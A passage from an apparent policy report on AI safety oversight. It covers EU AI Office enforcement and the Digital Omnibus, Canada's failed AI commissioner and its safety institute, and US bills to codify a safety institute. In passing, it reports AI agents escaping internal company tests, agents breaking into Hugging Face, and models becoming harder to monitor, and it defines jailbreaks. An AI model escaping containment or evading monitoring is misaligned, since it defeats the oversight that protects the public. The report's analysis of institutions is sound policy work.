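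In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg story summarized by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

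Four months of letters is a modest result, but not a bad one for a new enforcer. Investigators usually start by asking for documents, and a fine based on poor evidence may be overturned in court. The office also has few people to follow up the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Act may also not cover these incidents well. It exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests inside the companies, so legal experts doubted in October whether it applied. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument is reasonable, because an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but a company facing a fine would challenge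 it in court. Unlike an institute without statutory powers, which can investigate anything a developer is willing to show it, a statutory enforcer has to establish that the law covers the case.

Uuk reports that an open letter from several European groups, whose signatories include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, calls on the Commission to use its stronger powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The groups also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on information that providers report themselves, such as how much computing power they used. A false report could keep a model out of the strictest category, so the groups want the EU to be able to check these claims independently.

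### Reopening the Act

Legislators amended the AI Act when it was barely two years old. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The Parliament and the Council adopted them in June 2026, and they took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls them the first formal amendments to the Act.

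The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems. Six days before the rules for high-risk hiring tools and similar systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the legislators moved the date to December 2027. For such systems built into regulated products, they moved it from August 2027 to August 2028. They said the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their enforcement authorities in time.

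Duties set in legislation can also be temporary, as companies that had prepared for the original date learned. But postponing the rules took about eight months, the agreement of two institutions and a public text, whereas the Commission could have reorganized the AI Office much faster.

The same law expanded the office's role. The AI Act had already given it a role in supervising AI systems built on a developer's own model. A system is the product a person uses, such as a chatbot, and the model is the software underneath. The amended Article 75 makes the office "exclusively competent" for such systems when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. It does the same for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

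OpenAI's chatbot would normally fall under the office, while a start-up's chatbot built on OpenAI's model would fall under a national authority. The legislators left several kinds of sensitive systems to national authorities even when one company makes both the system and the model. These include systems for critical infrastructure, the courts and the police, and systems in products such as medical devices.

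The Omnibus also gave the office the usual powers of an inspector. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The office can accept a company's promises to change and make them binding. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company delays in cooperating or complying.

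Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable power to enter premises. The office can therefore search a developer's Dublin offices when investigating a chatbot, but has no express power to do so when investigating the model that runs it. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the Omnibus restricts the use of information from such an inspection only to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which also covers models. In either case, the office cannot inspect laboratories in San Francisco.

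Two less prominent provisions do more to protect the office's mission. First, if a national authority suspects that a system under the office's supervision breaks the Act, it can ask the office to investigate. The office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. Second, the office must publish its decisions on these systems, including the companies' names and any penalties. On a plain reading, this includes decisions to close a case for lack of grounds. Neither the American nor the British institute has any such duty. But the duty does not cover model evaluations under Article 92, where an unwelcome finding would matter most.

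The Commission's exclusive power also carries a risk. If the Commission loses interest in a developer's chatbot, no national authority can take over the case. A national authority can ask for reasons, but the Commission can answer and still do nothing. Concentrating the work in Brussels makes sense for companies that operate in all 27 member states, and most national authorities could not match the office's expertise. But it also makes the whole system depend on one institution's willingness to act.

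The new powers in the Omnibus belong to the Commission, which can decide internally whether the commissioners or their officials exercise them. The Omnibus says that the AI Office "shall adopt a decision" against a company that breaks the rules, which might suggest that the office has become a legal body of its own, but the legislators left its definition in Article 3(47) unchanged.

The Omnibus shows that when the legislature reopens a law, it can strengthen the enforcer as well as weaken the rules. A later amendment could cut the office's powers. The EU's executive has unusual control over whether this happens, because in almost all areas only the Commission can propose legislation. The Parliament and the Council cannot amend the Act without a Commission proposal, so a Commission that valued the office could protect it by declining to make one. If the Commission found the powers inconvenient,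 it could propose removing them, but it would need a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of member states.

### The agency the EU did not create

The EU's Parliament and Council can also pass a regulation that founds a specialized agency, such as the European Medicines Agency, with its own legal personality, director, management board and budget. The Commission cannot close such an agency or absorb its staff, because only another act of legislation can undo the founding regulation.

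In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with legal personality. It would mainly have coordinated and advised national authorities, so it would have been more independent than today's office but much less powerful. In the final Act, the legislators gave the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission. According to a recital reproduced by SpringLex, they did this to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level.

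EU case law limits how much power such an agency could have. The leading case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal for steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a bill it received under the scheme, and the Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's decision to collect the money.

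The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The treaties divide power among institutions, and companies can rely on that balance as a protection. If an institution could pass its political choices to a body not named in the treaties, people without political responsibility would be making them.

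The Court relaxed this position in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's supervisor for financial markets. The legislators had allowed ESMA to restrict short selling, the practice of selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The Court rejected Britain's argument that this gave an agency too much discretion. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult another body and review its restrictions at least every three months. Judges could check these conditions, so the power was lawful even though ESMA needed considerable judgement to use it.

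By this standard, an AI agency could very probably request documents and evaluate models. It could probably also impose fines if the law defined the offences and amounts precisely enough, since ESMA can already fine credit rating agencies.

Recalling a model would be harder to delegate. Suppose millions of people and thousands of companies use a model that turns out to give real help to someone attacking a power grid. Whoever decides on the recall has to weigh an uncertain danger against a large and certain disruption, with no settled formula for doing so. The legislators could narrow the choice as they did for short selling, by naming the dangerous capabilities, requiring the agency to consult the AI Board, and making any restriction lapse after a few months. But a narrower power would be less useful against dangers they had not thought of, which come up often in AI.

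An AI agency and the Commission could instead divide the work. The European Medicines Agency assesses a medicine and gives a scientific opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to authorize its sale. The EU has a similar arrangement for failing banks. A specialized board drafted the plan to wind up the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 that the plan became binding only because the Commission had endorsed it. Under this arrangement, the AI agency would test models and publish its opinions, and the commissioners would be accountable for deciding whether to recall a model.

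The main argument for a separate agency is that the Commission has too many other interests. It wants a European AI industry to grow and has made this one of the office's tasks. It also conducts trade policy with the United States, where the developers it is now questioning are based. Uuk summarizes a Financial Times report that the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI agreement, having so far failed to persuade President Trump. Commissioners might reasonably prefer not to fine OpenAI during such talks. An agency's director could still publish a damaging evaluation during them, especially if the founding regulation gave the director a fixed term and required publication.

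An agency would also have been slow to create. The Commission proposed the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, the legislators adopted its founding regulation in May 2024, and it began work in July 2025. On a similar timetable, an AI agency proposed in January 2024 would have begun work in early 2028. The AI Office began work within weeks and had two and a half years to recruit and learn before it could enforce anything.

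An agency independent of the Commission could still face political pressure. Member states usually have representatives on an agency's management board, and a government that wanted to protect its leading domestic AI company could use its seat to argue for leniency. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign but has less power over the head of an agency. A large developer may also take a letter more seriously if it comes from the institution that can fine it.

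An agency would clearly be harder to abolish or reorganize than the present office. It is much less clear that an agency would be better at stopping a dangerous model, since the Court's case law would probably still leave the hardest decision with the Commission. The strongest case is for separating only the evaluators, because their findings need the most protection and their work is the easiest to delegate.

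The AI Act already takes a small step in this direction by providing for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the office to a systemic risk and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission chooses the panel's members, but they do not take its instructions. The panel's warnings would be awkward to ignore, but it has no laboratory of its own and cannot make the Commission act.

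The Act also requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the office has enough powers and resources and whether it needs an upgrade. The Commission will be assessing its own department. If it concludes that Europe needs a separate agency, it would also have to propose the law that moves the work out of the Commission.

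## Canada: a commissioner whose law never passed and an institute that needed none

Canada's government tried to set up an AI regulator by statute and an AI safety institute by announcement, but only the institute opened. The regulator was to be an AI and Data Commissioner under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. Parliament never passed the bill. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who sponsored it, launched the institute in November 2024 while the bill was still in committee.

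### What the act would have regulated

Two of the bill's three acts dealt with privacy law, which parliamentary committees and privacy commissioners had wanted to reform for years. The third, on AI, surprised many people. The government had not consulted the public about it (Scassa 2023, *Regulating AI in Canada*). The prime minister's written instructions to Champagne had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, research and innovation.

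The act would have covered companies that design, sell or run AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. It would have exempted government institutions, as well as products controlled by the military and the intelligence agencies. The main duties concerned "high-impact" systems, which the cabinet would define later by regulation. As Charland, Savoie and van den Berg explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022), a company responsible for such a system would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and discriminatory output, keep records, and publish a plain description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

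The minister could have ordered a company to hand over its records, pay for an audit, or stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke its duties would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that caused serious injury, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%, and an individual could have gone to prison for almost five years.

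The American and British institutes have no powers like these, but the Canadian government did not design the act for the most capable models. It introduced the bill five months before ChatGPT's release, and the bill defined harm as injury or loss to an individual. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, a witness before a parliamentary committee objected that this definition would miss collective harms such as election interference.

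### An official of the minister's department

The bill covered the commissioner's post in one short section. According to the text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), the minister "may designate a senior official of the department" as commissioner "to assist the Minister" in administering and enforcing the act. The minister could delegate to the commissioner "any power, duty or function conferred on the Minister", except the power to make regulations.

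The commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The bill did not guarantee the commissioner's independence. It set no term of office or grounds for dismissal, so a minister who disliked a commissioner's decisions could have given the title to another official. The bill also said only that the minister "may" designate a commissioner, so the minister could lawfully have chosen not to designate one.

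The drafters did protect another body in the same bill. Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear privacy appeals and impose penalties. Charland and colleagues note that its members would have served terms of up to five years and the cabinet could have removed them only for cause. Canada's existing Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament rather than to a minister, began a seven-year term the same month the government introduced the bill. Although a tribunal needs more independence than an office that writes guidance, the AI commissioner might also have investigated companies and ordered them to withdraw products. Companies and the public both have reason to want such decisions kept away from politics.

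### The promoter as regulator

Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), exists partly to help Canadian industry grow. Scassa objected that the minister who would oversee the AI act was also responsible for supporting the AI industry, and that the government had neither created an independent regulator nor given the job to an existing one. She recommended scrapping the act and starting again with a proper consultation.

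Maroussia Lévesque and Florian Martin-Bariteau, quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), wrote that the minister would write the rules and also be "the de facto judge, jury and executioner". Jim Balsillie, who once co-led the company behind the BlackBerry, told MPs that the promoter of AI would also be its regulator, according to openparliament.ca.

The critics largely agreed on a remedy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* called for a commissioner who was an independent agent of Parliament, like the Privacy Commissioner, and a separate tribunal to impose penalties. *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, from the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, also proposed that Parliament appoint the commissioner, and asked for enough money and staff to do the job.

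The conflict between promoting AI and policing it came from the choice of minister, which the bill left to the cabinet. A later cabinet could have dealt with it by a simple order moving responsibility for the act from industry to, say, justice, but the commissioner would still have worked for a minister.

Keeping a new regulator inside a department also has some advantages. The regulator can start with the department's lawyers and offices, and the people who see how companies respond to the rules can help rewrite them. Champagne's department had planned to separate the commissioner's office from its other activities. But without a guarantee in the act, a later minister could have ended that separation as easily as any other internal arrangement.

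### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023, Champagne sent the Commons industry committee a large set of amendments. In the accompanying guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged concerns about a conflict of interest and the extent of the minister's powers.

The amendments would have given the commissioner powers directly. The commissioner could have entered a company's premises, copied its data and tested its models, given reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the act or was likely to. The minister could have asked for an audit, but without such grounds the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. The commissioner would also have had to publish an annual report.

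The government also extended the act to general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable harms, test its safeguards and have a third party check its compliance. These changes would have made the commissioner something close to an AI safety body with legal powers. But the amended act would have applied only once a company put a system on the market or into use, so it probably would not have covered the AI agents that escaped from companies' internal tests in 2026.

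The amendments would have given the commissioner real independence, but a minister could easily have gotten around it. The duty to refuse an unjustified audit would have helped companies that a minister wanted to harass. It would have done less to protect the public from a minister who wanted the commissioner to leave a company alone, because that minister could still replace the commissioner. The amendments also gave the minister all the commissioner's powers while the post was vacant, so a minister could have taken back those powers by leaving it empty.

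ISED said that the commissioner "would still sit within" the department and that the minister would keep the power to order companies to take remedial action. Jennifer Quaid, a competition law specialist, told MPs in December that the act needed an independent, well-resourced institution behind it and that the commissioner could not do the work alone, according to openparliament.ca. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, still listed the lack of an independent commissioner among the most important unresolved problems, citing the Assembly of First Nations.

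### How the bill died

More than 200 MPs voted to approve Bill C-27 in principle in April 2023, ten months after its introduction. According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the industry committee held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024 but did not send it back to the full House, and the bill never reached the Senate.

The government caused some of this delay. Champagne announced at the first of those meetings that he was considering amendments, and the committee waited two months for the full text of the changes to the AI act. MPs had to start again on a long, technical set of clauses that the department could have discussed with critics before June 2022. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, a scholarly study of the act's failure, attributes the criticism and delays that followed to omissions in the original drafting.

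On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and government bills that have not passed die with it. The act that would have created the commissioner therefore died, although MPs had not voted it down.

Better drafting might have got the bill through before then, but this is hard to know. The Liberals had no majority in the Commons, the bill also contained two contested privacy acts, and many other bills died on the same day for reasons unrelated to their quality.

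The obstacles that protect an American statute from repeal also make a new one hard to pass. Canada has fewer of these obstacles, but its prime minister can stop a bill in a way an American president cannot, by asking for the parliamentary session to end. Trudeau did this because of concerns about his own future and his party's, and his government's AI bill died as a side effect.

### An institute by announcement

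The institute, unlike the commissioner, needed no new law. The government promised C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024, as Brooks noted in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), and Champagne opened the institute in Montréal seven months later. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference among the dangers.

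The institute's C$50 million covers five years, or about C$10 million a year. It makes up about 2% of the C$2.4 billion in AI-related funding reported in CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety*.

A small office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) runs the institute's policy and international work, while most of the research happens elsewhere. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, describes two research streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that funds science, supports projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council, a federal laboratory with its own act of Parliament, carries out projects that the government chooses.

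By late 2025 CIFAR had awarded ten grants for short, risky projects and set up two longer projects, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on AI models that handle minority dialects badly. The National Research Council had started 13 projects, including work on detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous agents and methods for evaluating models. The institute had also agreed to put C$1 million into alignment research with its British counterpart, and had worked with other countries' institutes to test models in languages such as Cantonese and Farsi.

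This research is useful, but it makes the institute more a funder and coordinator than a testing team on the British model. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) had asked at the start, in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, whether it would concentrate on the most serious risks of future systems. The answer so far is mixed. Dialect bias is worth studying, but it would not be the main reason to create a safety institute. The institute also has an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere. It has no power to demand access to models, so it depends on companies' consent or on what partner institutes choose to share.

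Spreading the work across several organizations could protect it. CIFAR and the National Research Council would still employ or fund people who know the subject if a minister closed the office in ISED, and they could finish projects that were already funded. But they could not represent Canada in the international network of institutes or turn research into advice for ministers, the work that most needs a government office.

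The critics' complaint about the commissioner also applies to the institute, which sits in the same department. It matters less there because the institute can't punish anyone. But a minister who wants Canadians to adopt AI may not welcome a finding that a Canadian company's model is unsafe, and no law requires the institute to publish one.

The institute has so far outlasted Champagne's time in the job and Trudeau's government. It now answers to Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Its survival is only weak evidence of durability, since Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney belong to the party that founded it.

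### What the government has proposed since

On 15 June 2026 Solomon introduced a new privacy bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains that the bill would create the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would take over privacy regulation of private companies from the Privacy Commissioner. The bill contains no successor to the AI act. In August it had still not moved past first reading, according to the Parliament of Canada.

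The government's other recent moves rely on money and diplomacy. In September, Solomon said he had talked to other governments about an international organization for AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The same week, he cited C$150 million for AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build safer AI (Global News, *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*, 2026). That is three times the institute's initial five-year budget. In October, he renewed Canada's AI security partnership with Britain during a visit to London, which his department announced on October 13 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*).

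None of this gives the institute a statutory basis or revives the proposal for a commissioner. The omission from Bill C-36 is the most revealing, because the government was already asking Parliament to create a new regulator and could have included AI safety in its work.

### What each route produced

| | Commissioner, 2022 bill | Commissioner, 2023 amendments | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
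| How the body begins | The minister may designate an official | The minister may designate an official | The minister announced it |
| Power to investigate companies | Only what the minister delegates | Own power to audit companies and test models | None |
| Fixed term for its head | None in the bill | None in the amendments | None in law |
| Duty to publish | None | Annual report | None in law |
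| Result | Never existed | Never existed | Open since November 2024 |

Canada worked for two and a half years on a statute that would have created a commissioner, but it never passed. The government created an institute in seven months through a budget promise and an announcement. A government that insists on a statute before it opens an AI safety body may therefore end up without one. American bills to codify the US institute have also stalled, but the risk is greatest when a body cannot start work until its bill passes. Canada opened its institute separately from the bill, but the institute lacks the powers the bill would have created to inspect companies and order them to withdraw systems.

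Prorogation killed the AI act, but the government could have reintroduced it and chose not to. It did reintroduce the privacy reforms, which died in an earlier bill when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, died again in 2025, and are now in their third version. One failed bill is also weak evidence of how often such bills fail. The EU's AI Act passed after about three years, longer than Bill C-27 survived.

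The commissioner's case also shows that creating a post by statute can still leave the government in control of it. Under the 2022 bill, the post itself, the appointment and the commissioner's powers would all have depended on the minister. The act's provisions would have come into force only when the cabinet ordered it. Even if Parliament had passed the bill in 2024, ministers could have kept the law from taking effect and left the post vacant without repealing anything.

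A commissioner might still have become fairly independent in practice. Officials can build a reputation that makes them awkward to overrule, and the annual report proposed in the 2023 amendments would have given the commissioner a regular way to address the public. But that independence would have depended on who held the job and how ministers treated them, and Canada never appointed anyone.

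## Putting an existing institute into law: what the bills fix and what they leave open

Canada's commissioner could not start work until Parliament passed a bill, but the US institute is already open, so American legislators only have to decide what a law would add. Since 2024 they have drafted four bills to write the institute into law and a fifth that would create a new office to regulate advanced AI. Congress has not enacted any of them.

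### The bills so far

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, first introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, when the institute was five months old. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress, and they reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) says the new version reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. Lutnick had changed the institute's name and purpose without asking Congress, and the senators copied his changes into their bill, which would give the executive's latest decisions the protection of statute.

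The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would add a section on the institute to NIST's founding statute. The institute's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions range from examining safeguards against chemical and biological weapons to keeping a list of occupations that need more training. The section sets no end date for the institute, but it neither specifies who would lead it nor authorizes any money.

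One clause would let a company mark information it shares as confidential, so that only the company and the center could see it. This would keep the information from White House staff, and also from intelligence analysts who might need it.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has pressed for codification, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act in spring 2026. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals based on the work of a House task force, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would require NIST's director to establish the center, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The director would either lead the center or choose someone else to do so. Most of the center's activities would be optional.

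Lieu's bill has the best protection for honest findings. A 2007 law led science agencies to adopt policies against suppressing or distorting research results. The bill would require the center to follow those policies and let its staff, outside researchers and members of the public report violations anonymously.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious draft on 2 June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place the center under the Department of Commerce rather than NIST. The center would license private auditors to inspect the developers of the most advanced models, review the auditors' reports and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General. It would also have to publish periodic summaries of the audits' findings. It could charge fees to auditors and the largest developers,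 and spend the money without a further vote in Congress. The draft would also override many state laws on AI.

On 18 June, Obernolte then introduced a separate bill on the institute alone, the AI Security and Innovation Act. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

| Bill | Where the center would sit | Who would choose its head | Money authorized | When it would end |
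|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2026 version) | NIST | Not specified | No sum | No end date |
| American Leadership in AI Act | NIST | NIST's director, who may also serve | $10 million for 2027 | After six years |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Department of Commerce | The Secretary | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | After three years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST | The Secretary, through NIST's head | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | After five years |

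The regulatory half of the June draft returned on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, with five original co-sponsors, including Trahan. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license auditors.

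*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill never mentions the existing institute. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions and authorizes no money for the office, but three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The essay predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office", which seems right unless Congress adds the missing provisions.

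The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June, a week after its introduction. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add provisions on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

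Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate AI safety bill, but their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the November election.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act, clause by clause

The 16 June text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. It does not mention the existing institute, its staff or its agreements with developers. The Secretary would presumably comply by renaming the institute, giving it its fourth name.

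The drafters left two naming errors in the text. Their entry for the table of contents still has "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", and they call NIST's head the Under Secretary for "Standards and Innovation" instead of Standards and Technology. Courts generally overlook such errors, but someone should correct them before a vote.

The Secretary would have three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. The bill sets no term of office and no grounds for dismissal, gives the Senate no role, and has no deadline for replacing a director who leaves.

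The director's duties are the strongest part of the bill. The director "shall" evaluate the most capable AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, whereas NIST has no duty today to test any company's model. The director would also have to assess defences against seven kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Other duties include comparing American and foreign capabilities and helping NIST's laboratories write standards.

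Developers would still decide whether to share an unreleased model. Their voluntary agreements with the center could cover both classified and unclassified evaluations, which would go beyond the institute's current remit. Two weeks earlier, Trump had given other departments the lead on classified cyber testing, and the bill would not change that.

The director would decide whether to publish an evaluation. Information that a developer supplies would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could release it only with the developer's consent. The center would not need consent for a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it could publish a full account of that model's flaws, but it might have to negotiate with an American developer over which details to publish. Even if every published report was accurate, readers would get a misleading impression of which country's models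 are safer.

The bill would give the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement power. It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a developer shares to regulate the activities that information concerns. NIST already offers companies similar protection in its critical infrastructure work, and the bill would extend the idea to AI testing.

**Money and staff.** The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress appropriated for the institute in fiscal 2026. The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. NIST now has 15 such posts across all its fields. The bill's limit is carelessly drafted, because it applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the center's ordinary employees. Read literally, it would let the Secretary appoint only 15 people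 in total, which cannot have been the intent.

**Reports to Congress.** Each year the Secretary would send two committees a report on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The committees already have a general right to request information from NIST, but this report would come without a request.

A sunset clause would end the whole section after five years. Until then, abolishing the center would require a new law. Afterward, the Secretary could close it or keep it open by departmental decision, as now, and its supporters would need a new law to preserve its mandate.

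Five years is still long enough to be useful. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, it would protect the center until early 2032, including the first three years of the next presidency. This is the right period to cover because American agencies are in most danger after a change of party. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would run out about a year into that presidency.

### What changed in committee

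The committee argued mostly about resources. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He offered another to remove the limit on expert hires, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the sum to endanger the bill's progress.

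The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the vote, keeps the authorized sum, the limit of 15 experts, the five-year life and the director's freedom not to publish evaluations, but rewrites other parts of the bill. A committee normally votes on such a substitute in place of the original text.

The substitute drops the center's duty to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. NIST's laboratories publish such documents anyway, so the change matters less than it seems. But the first text required the center to publish only these documents and a definition of the systems it covers.

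The substitute also changes who decides which AI systems the center has to evaluate. The first text left the definition to the center's director and NIST's head, while the substitute would require them to coordinate it with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence, the federal cybersecurity agency and others. Their advice would be useful because they know about threats that NIST may not see. However, "coordination" usually means that officials continue discussions until nobody objects, and this would give a White House that wanted a particular company's models left out a formal opportunity to ask for that.

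A new clause on integrity requires the center's publications to follow the internal review procedures of NIST's laboratories. This review would make it harder for a political appointee to rewrite a finding quietly, because reviewers would have seen the original. But the procedures apply only as far as the director considers "practicable and appropriate". The clause also doesn't cover reports that the director never submits for publication.

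The substitute widens the range of people the director should consult. The June text required consultation with AI developers before the center published any standard. Under the substitute, the director should seek views from the private sector, including small businesses, universities and non-profits. This is an improvement, since developers should not be the only outsiders with a say in how the government tests their products.

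### Would the law have prevented what happened?

If Congress had passed the June text at the end of 2024, using the institute's name at the time, the institute would have been a statutory body when Trump took office. Over the next two years, it was in fact renamed twice and lost its directors, the White House reportedly began to supervise it informally, its evaluations stopped appearing, and its budget stayed small. Of these changes and constraints, the law would have prevented only the renamings, and only in a formal sense.

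Lutnick could not have changed a name that Congress had written into law, and the order on "super intelligence" applied only to non-statutory documents. But an administration can use another name in practice. The bill refers to the Secretary of Defense, still the legal title, while the administration calls the department the Department of War. Officials could have put a new name on the institute's website and press releases and kept the legal name for contracts.

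The 2025 change of mission would also have been mostly lawful under the bill, which is about security, foreign competitors and American leadership. These were Lutnick's priorities, and he could have dropped the language of safety and trust without neglecting any listed duty. The bill would have prevented him from telling the institute to stop evaluating American models altogether, which is an improvement on the present position. But a director could meet the duty to evaluate them with a few superficial tests a year, since the bill sets no minimum number or standard.

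The law would have done almost nothing to prevent turnover among directors. The administration could still have hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor could still have resigned. The only deadline gave the Secretary three months to make the first appointment, and the Secretary would have met it long before then. The LessWrong essay also mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and the well-known AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Better pay for 15 experts might have kept a few specialists, but not those who left for reasons other than money.

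The bill would probably have made White House supervision of the institute easier to justify. It would require the director to consult the White House science office and would entitle the director to join any White House process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would have given the institute a better claim to help plan the June 2026 testing programme, but they do not forbid White House officials from asking for a draft or suggesting changes to it.

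The annual report would have had to cover the required consultations. Congress might then have learned from the Commerce Department, rather than from anonymous former officials, that the institute was in regular contact with the science office. But an informal request from another part of the White House might not have appeared in the report.

The silence since the summer would have been just as lawful under the bills. They would have made one small difference, by naming the institute's director as the person who decides on publication. A Secretary who ordered a report withheld would be overriding a decision Congress had assigned to the director, and the director could tell a committee so. But the Secretary could then dismiss the director. If NIST's head filled in while the post was vacant, the decision would fall to someone who also had the rest of the agency to protect.

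Congress could easily write a better clause, requiring the director to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, leaving out classified material and anything that would help an attacker. The director would also have to tell the two committees about every report withheld and give the reason. This would not guarantee candour, but a director who neither published a summary nor told the committees why would be breaking the law, and members could ask about it.

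The bill would have set a higher budget target for the institute without providing the money, so the Appropriations Committees could still have given it the same $10 million.

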